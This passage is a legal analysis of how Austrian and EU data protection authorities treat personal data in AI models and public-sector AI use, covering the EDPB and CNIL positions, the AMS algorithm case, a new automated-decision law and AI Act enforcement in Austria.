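Authorities have discretion over the consequences. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits on processing and the erasure of unlawfully processed data. In its detailed reasoning, the EDPB also mentions an order to delete the model itself, which could cost a developer far more than a fine.

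#### What is left of the Hamburg theses

The first thesis holds only for models that their controllers can show to be anonymous. The same limit applies to the exclusion of data subjects' rights over the model. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* likewise concludes that the board seems to disagree with the view that these rights do not apply to the model. No one disputed that they apply to prompts and answers. The third thesis remains correct for anonymised models, but a company that deploys any other model without asking about its origin can no longer rely on the thesis.

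HmbBfDI had presented its paper as a contribution to the debate, based on what it knew at the time. In November 2025, after the opinion, the index by LfDI Baden-Württemberg still listed the paper under Hamburg.

### 2025: the CNIL's instructions for developers

France's CNIL accepted the board's test and set out what developers should do. It published its final recommendations on information and individual rights in February 2025, on legitimate interests and web scraping in June, and on the status of models in July.

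The CNIL treats legitimate interests as a realistic legal basis for training. Its 2024 draft, from which Keber quotes, accepted research, fraud detection, product improvement and chatbot development as possible interests, and a commercial aim did not count against the developer. An interest was not legitimate if nobody could lawfully deploy the planned system. The draft also recommended anonymising or pseudonymising collected data quickly and using synthetic data where this does not harm the model's performance. The final version adds conditions for scraping. Developers should define in advance what they collect, delete irrelevant data as soon as they notice it, and exclude websites that object through technical signals such as a robots.txt file.

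To establish whether the GDPR applies to a model, the CNIL expects developers to test whether it reveals personal data and to document the results. It also distinguishes the model from the system around it. A model may contain extractable personal data that a chatbot's users cannot realistically reach, because the provider restricts access and filters the output. The CNIL allows the provider to show that such a system falls outside the GDPR even though the model does not, but the filters must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

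The recommendations on individual rights are the most practical part. When somebody requests access, the developer of a generative model should query the model with suitable prompts, based on details the person supplies, to see what it has memorised. For rectification or erasure, the developer changes the training data and retrains the model unless that would be disproportionate. It can collect requests and handle them in the next scheduled training run instead of retraining after each one, as long as it meets the legal deadlines. It should also make sure that companies using the model switch to the new version.

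The CNIL accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. It prefers general rules that keep personal data out of answers over a blacklist of people who have complained, because a list of their names is itself sensitive.

This solution is pragmatic, but it can be challenged legally. Article 17 GDPR, the right to erasure, has a closed list of exceptions that does not include disproportionate effort, although other articles of the regulation do mention it. The CNIL derives the limit from the developer's own rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business. The German authorities generally do not regard a filter as erasure. In guidance that Keber quotes, they also require that erasure make it permanently impossible to link the data to the person again, which a filter cannot guarantee if the weights stay the same. On the other hand, a strict reading could force a developer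 to repeat a training run costing millions because of one wrong date of birth, and courts would probably be reluctant to order that.

### Where the FAQ stands

The November 2025 index compares 13 guidance documents under ten headings and marks whether each one covers the subject. The DSB's FAQ has these entries:

| Heading | Entry for the FAQ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Covered |
| Data minimisation and purpose limitation | Covered |
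| Transparency | Covered |
| Automated decisions | Covered |
| Legal bases | General remarks only |
| Access and erasure | General remarks only |
| What counts as personal data | Nothing |
| Joint controllers | Nothing |
| Privacy by design | Nothing |
| Impact assessments | Nothing |

The FAQ therefore did not answer the question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed. The index records only which subjects a document covers, so an empty entry does not show the DSB's opinion. The DSB may also have filled gaps since the date of the index.

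The answer on transparency in the 2024 text refers to an item on data subjects' rights, so the text must have had one. LfDI Baden-Württemberg marks changes since the first edition of July 2024 in a second version of its index, and it marks none for the DSB. In the same period, the CNIL's entry on access and erasure, previously empty, gained a separate how-to sheet.

The DSB has pointed to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 for what its own guidance lacks. In the slides for his March 2026 talk, Schmidl listed the German text of the opinion after the FAQ and the two circulars. The opinion is the place to start for an Austrian developer that wants to know whether its model contains personal data. Some questions will remain, since according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg the opinion covers erasure but not accuracy or the right of access.

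### One false statement, four positions

A physiotherapist in Graz discovers that an insurer's chatbot keeps falsely telling customers she lost her licence in 2019. She asks the insurer to erase the statement. The insurer uses a language model that another company developed and runs in the cloud.

The insurer is the right party to contact because it uses the chatbot for its own purposes. German guidance quoted by Keber often treats the cloud provider in such a case as a processor, which must help the insurer fulfil people's rights. The developer remains the controller for the training. The insurer normally has one month to respond under Article 12 GDPR.

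The insurer should first look for the source of the error. Many chatbots add material from a database or a web search to the user's question before the model processes it. If the claim is in the insurer's own database, an employee can correct it in minutes without considering the model's weights. If the claim still appears after the insurer has switched these sources off, the model is producing it. The model may have memorised a false forum post or combined her name with somebody else's disciplinary case.

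Under the Hamburg theses, the physiotherapist can demand access to, correction of and, where the conditions are met, erasure of her data in the chatbot's input and output. She cannot demand any change to the model. The insurer would delete or correct stored conversations that contain the claim and stop the chatbot from repeating it, probably with a filter. That would satisfy her if the filter worked, but a customer who misspells her name or asks in English might still get the old answer, and she would have to complain again.

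The EDPB's approach requires an assessment of the model. If the claim comes from a post in the training data, an ordinary question is enough to retrieve personal data about her, which is strong evidence that the model is not anonymous. Her rights then extend to the model, although the opinion does not prescribe a technique for correcting it. An invented claim is harder to classify, because the test concerns the extraction of training data and nobody wrote that she lost her licence. Other facts about her may still be extractable, but the invented claim alone does not prove that. The insurer must correct the answer in either case.

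The CNIL's recommendations offer the clearest sequence of steps. The insurer forwards the request to the developer, which tests the model with the prompts that produced the claim, removes the false post from its training data and includes the correction in the next training run. Until then, a filter blocks the claim. If retraining is disproportionate, the filter may have to be enough. A general filtering rule would suit this chatbot, since it does not need to discuss any private person's professional record.

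In a checklist that Keber reproduces, Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector also suggests retraining the model specifically to change its output if personal data emerge only in response to certain prompts. It advises controllers to ask the person for the prompt if they need it to find the data. The physiotherapist should therefore include the exact wording of the questions and screenshots of the answers in her request.

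The FAQ's 2024 answer on accuracy sets out duties to correct false data and to warn people, but it does not settle whether a filter is enough or whether the physiotherapist can insist on retraining. The DSB would have to decide that from Articles 16 and 17 GDPR, presumably with the help of the board's opinion. The noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth has already raised a very similar question with the DSB.

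## 2026: public bodies, automated decisions and enforcement of the AI Act

On 13 January 2026, Schmidl wrote to all federal ministries, the provincial governments, several courts, the chambers, and the umbrella organisations of the universities and social insurance funds. In the letter, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) said that public bodies were increasingly relying on AI because of budget cuts. It attached its May 2024 circular for the public sector, which is stricter than the one for companies.

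### Official authority needs a statute

A public body exercises official authority when it issues binding decisions, for example on residence permits. According to the letter, it may then process personal data, with or without AI, only if an explicit and sufficiently precise statute allows it. This rule comes from section 1(2) of the Austrian Data Protection Act (DSG), which has constitutional rank. The DSB cites the Constitutional Court, which requires the statute to let anyone foresee when an authority may process their data and for which tasks. The legislature has to regulate each field separately, so a general clause allowing authorities to use modern technology would hardly be enough.

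A private company, such as a bank that wants to use AI to detect forged documents, can argue that its interest in preventing fraud outweighs its customers' interests. A residence permit office can't make this argument because Article 6(1) GDPR excludes authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. If no suitable statute exists, parliament has to pass one first. The letter omits the exceptions in Section 1(2) for consent and for a person's vital interests, but someone who needs a residence permit can rarely refuse consent freely.

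In the circular, the Datenschutzbehörde exempts public bodies from the strict rule when they act under private law, which would include a municipality buying office equipment. But the rule applies even where the AI Act does not, as in national defence.

### When preparing a decision counts as making it

In the letter, the DSB also warns that, in its view, Article 22 GDPR can apply when an AI system does much of the work of preparing a decision, even if a person takes the final decision. It recommends that authorities fully document how they use the system and how much influence people actually have on the outcome.

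This reading relies on the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender's conduct depends heavily on that score. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, since the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

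Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), adopted this test in a June 2026 ruling on credit scores. It held that an automated result has a sufficient effect on a person if it plays a decisive role in somebody else's decision about them.

The test will also matter for AI tools that do not produce scores. According to APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), a government press release, the federal administration is building AI into its electronic files and plans to finish the rollout by the end of 2026. Officials will be able to have a file summarised instead of searching it page by page. A summary does not rate anyone, and an official who checks it against the documents still makes the decision. But if staff at the residence permit office stop opening the documents, an omission in the summary could determine the outcome of an application. Following the DSB's advice would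 then mean recording which documents the official read and whether they departed from the summary.

### The AMS algorithm

Austria's employment service, the AMS, began developing a model in 2016 to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The model used age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the case. Its inputs did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing. It calculated the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then choose the support. The AMS planned to require advisers to use the system from January 2021.

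The DSB banned the processing in August 2020, effective from the planned launch date, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It reasoned that the score created new information about a person, so the law had to mention it expressly. It also saw a breach of Article 22, because only internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, and an adviser under time pressure might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020, and the DSB appealed.

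The highest administrative court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and decided two weeks later. Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) set the lower court's judgment aside but rejected the DSB's first argument. The court held that, under the GDPR, a law that describes a public task clearly enough can be a sufficient basis even if it does not name the particular processing. The employment service act listed the permitted data and tied them to the task of finding people work. Section 1(2) DSG did not apply. The AMS judgment therefore does not support the strict requirement in the 2026 letter, which has to rest on the Constitutional Court's rulings.

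The judgment supports the letter's position on Article 22. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's summary, the lower court had to investigate further whether Article 22 applied, and if it did, nothing in the employment service act permitted the processing. The authority concludes in the letter that a statute authorising automated decisions must also contain safeguards for the people affected, and that the processing is unlawful without them.

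On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS, finding that its system did not breach the GDPR, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the DSB could still attempt an extraordinary one. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court ruled this way because advisers had received comprehensive training, could correct the score, and always interviewed jobseekers before assessing them.

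The victory came too late to save the project. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that it had deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing development work worth around €2.5 million. He ruled out reviving the system and said that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations used then.

The DSB sent its letter four months after the ruling, but the letter cites only the 2023 judgment and not the outcome. An authority planning a similar system should know both. The AMS won on the same facts that the DSB now tells authorities to document. But it had never introduced the system nationwide, so the court could hardly examine years of routine use. An authority already using such a system should expect questions about how often its staff overrule it.

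### A new law on automated administrative decisions

Parliament has since created a legal basis for AI in administrative procedure. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the National Council amended the General Administrative Procedure Act on 23 September. The amendment covers chatbots that help people file applications, fully automated decisions, and benefits that an authority grants without an application. The Federal Council, parliament's second chamber, approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

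Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, said full automation could be used for fee notices and general subsidies. Authorities must label automated decisions. Anyone who receives one can object within two weeks, and a human official must then decide the case afresh. This resembles the human review in Article 22(3) GDPR and partly provides the safeguards the DSB demands.

It is less clear that the amendment is precise enough. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that each authority, not parliament, will decide where to automate. The Freedom Party's Markus Tschank called the law a blanket authorisation without clearly defined limits. Veit Dengler, an independent member, wanted it to distinguish between generative AI and other automation. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works had already criticised the draft in its *Beilage Offener Brief* for lacking concrete parameters.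 It also argued that spot checks by the authority that runs the system are not independent control.

The governing parties replied that no decision would simply be left to an AI and that the amendment concerns the automated use of existing data. That may be true of a fee notice calculated from a fixed tariff. An AI assessment of whether a residence permit applicant can support herself is different. The DSB's letter suggests that the residence law itself would have to specify which data the system may use and under what conditions. A general procedure act probably cannot replace such a provision.

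### The DSB's tasks under the AI Act

The AI Act gives data protection authorities two roles beyond their work under the GDPR. Under Article 77, an authority that protects fundamental rights can demand the documentation the Act requires for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if it needs the documentation for its own work. In 2024, Austria notified the European Commission that the DSB is such an authority. In an investigation into recruitment software, for example, the DSB could use these documents to check what an employer says about the system.

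The second role is market surveillance, which includes the power to demand corrective measures. Article 74(8) covers high-risk systems in these fields:

- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes
- biometrics, where authorities use it for law enforcement, border management, justice or democracy

Schmidl added in his March 2026 talk that the surveillance authority in these fields carries out conformity assessments, the checks a system must pass before use. The DSB might also become responsible for enforcing some of the Act's bans on AI practices.

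The DSB could thus have two roles in supervising an AI system that assesses residence permit applications. As data protection authority, it would check whether a statute allows the processing, and as market surveillance authority, whether the system meets the Act's technical and organisational requirements.

#### Austria's missing authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess AI systems. Austria missed the deadline. Chancellor Stocker (2026) told parliament on 2 June that ministries were still coordinating a draft implementing law, including its penalties. He also said the data protection authority "or an equivalent authority" was to supervise the fields in Article 74(8), so the DSB's role will not be certain until the law passes.

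Austria's Green party complained at the end of July that nobody in the country could enforce the Act (Grüne, 2026), and on 28 October it was still calling for an authority to be set up (Grüne, 2026). According to News.at's *Pröll* (2026), the state secretary said on 21 November that he hoped to have an AI complaints office by the end of the year, where people could report problems such as missing AI labels. The coalition was still negotiating and had disagreed about the basic structure. NEOS, one of the governing parties, wanted a single authority for all digital matters.

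Stocker pointed out that existing supervision continues in the meantime, which includes the DSB's work under the GDPR.

#### More cases, fewer staff

The DSB's staff shrank from 72 people at the end of 2024 to 58 at the end of 2025, according to its annual reports. Its permanent posts remained at the equivalent of 51 full-time jobs, but since July 2025 it has been unable to replace most of its trainees. Its budget was due to fall from €6.1 million in 2025 to €5.9 million in 2026. The DSB reported in its first newsletter of 2026 that complaints had risen noticeably over the same period. Schmidl listed complaints written with AI among the year's difficulties.

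The authority now gives priority to complaints, which it is legally obliged to handle. It opens investigations on its own initiative only when it has concrete grounds to suspect a serious infringement, and it pays particular attention to groups such as children and employees. It answers written requests for legal information only by referring people to its website, which makes the FAQ more important for anyone with a question about AI.

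According to the activity report, the DSB will not be able to perform its new tasks without additional staff, especially people with technical training. The warning is credible, even though the DSB has an interest in arguing for a larger budget, because auditing a border control system requires skills that a team made up largely of lawyers is unlikely to have.

### When the high-risk rules apply

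The DSB also wrote in January that most of the AI Act now applied, in particular the rules on prohibited practices and the requirements for high-risk systems. The rules on prohibited practices had applied since 2 February 2025, but the high-risk requirements did not yet apply. Under the timetable then in force, the requirements for uses such as recruitment and migration were to apply from 2 August 2026, as Stocker confirmed in June, and those for AI in certain regulated products a year later.

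The EU then amended the Act through *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (Europäische Union, 2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the August date. In the recitals, the legislators cite late technical standards and late national supervision as reasons for the changes, and mention providers still preparing for the high-risk requirements. The Commission had originally proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for these requirements to start applying to the uses in Annex III. The DSB's statement was therefore probably still premature at the end of 2026, and an authority should base its planning on the amended Article 113.

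The transparency duties started on 2 August 2026. A company must now tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, in addition to giving them the privacy information the FAQ requires.

The amendment also changes one of the AI Act's two special rules on personal data. Article 10(5) had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore test its recruitment software for ethnic bias itself instead of relying on the maker. The conditions and safeguards of Article 10(5) continue to apply.

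### The proposed changes to the GDPR

A separate proposal of 19 November 2025, the general digital omnibus, would change the GDPR itself. The DSB's activity report lists the proposal's main points, but not the Commission's proposed change to Article 22.

| Proposed change | Effect on the FAQ |
|---|---|
| Developing or operating AI can be a legitimate interest (new Article 88c) | Legal basis: would confirm the DSB's view that this ground is available |
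| New exception for special categories of data in AI development and operation (Article 9) | Legal basis: would remove a major obstacle to training on scraped text |
| No compatibility test for some reuse of data (Article 5) | Purpose limitation: would need an exception |
| No notice where the circumstances make the processing clear (Article 13) | Transparency: some chatbot operators might have to explain less |
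| Contract exception applies even if a human could decide (Article 22) | Automated decisions: the DSB could hardly keep the word "strictly" |
| Breach reports only for high risks, within 96 hours (Article 33) | Security: fewer leaks through tools such as the online translator would need reporting |

Two other changes concern subjects that the FAQ did not cover in November 2025. First, data would no longer be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person they relate to. A company running somebody else's language model could then argue more easily that the model contains no personal data, even if its developer can extract such data from it. Second, an EU-wide list would determine when an impact assessment is necessary, and the DSB's own ordinances would no longer be needed.

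In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde noted that the omnibus proposal goes well beyond the usual technical adjustments, and expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years. On that estimate, the changes would not become law before the end of 2027. Even then, Article 88c would do little for the residence permit office, which cannot rely on legitimate interests and would still need its statute.

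The EDPB's guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act could affect the FAQ sooner, because they need no legislation. According to Schmidl, the board's technology subgroup was still drafting them in March 2026, and a separate task force was handling enforcement in AI cases. The DSB promised in 2024 to contribute actively, but to save staff time it now attends subgroup meetings only on topics of essential interest to it.

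The guidelines would be particularly useful on human oversight. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and override its output, while whether Article 22 GDPR applies depends on how much influence they actually have on a decision. A residence permit office could install every control the Act requires and still make automated decisions if its officials never use those controls.
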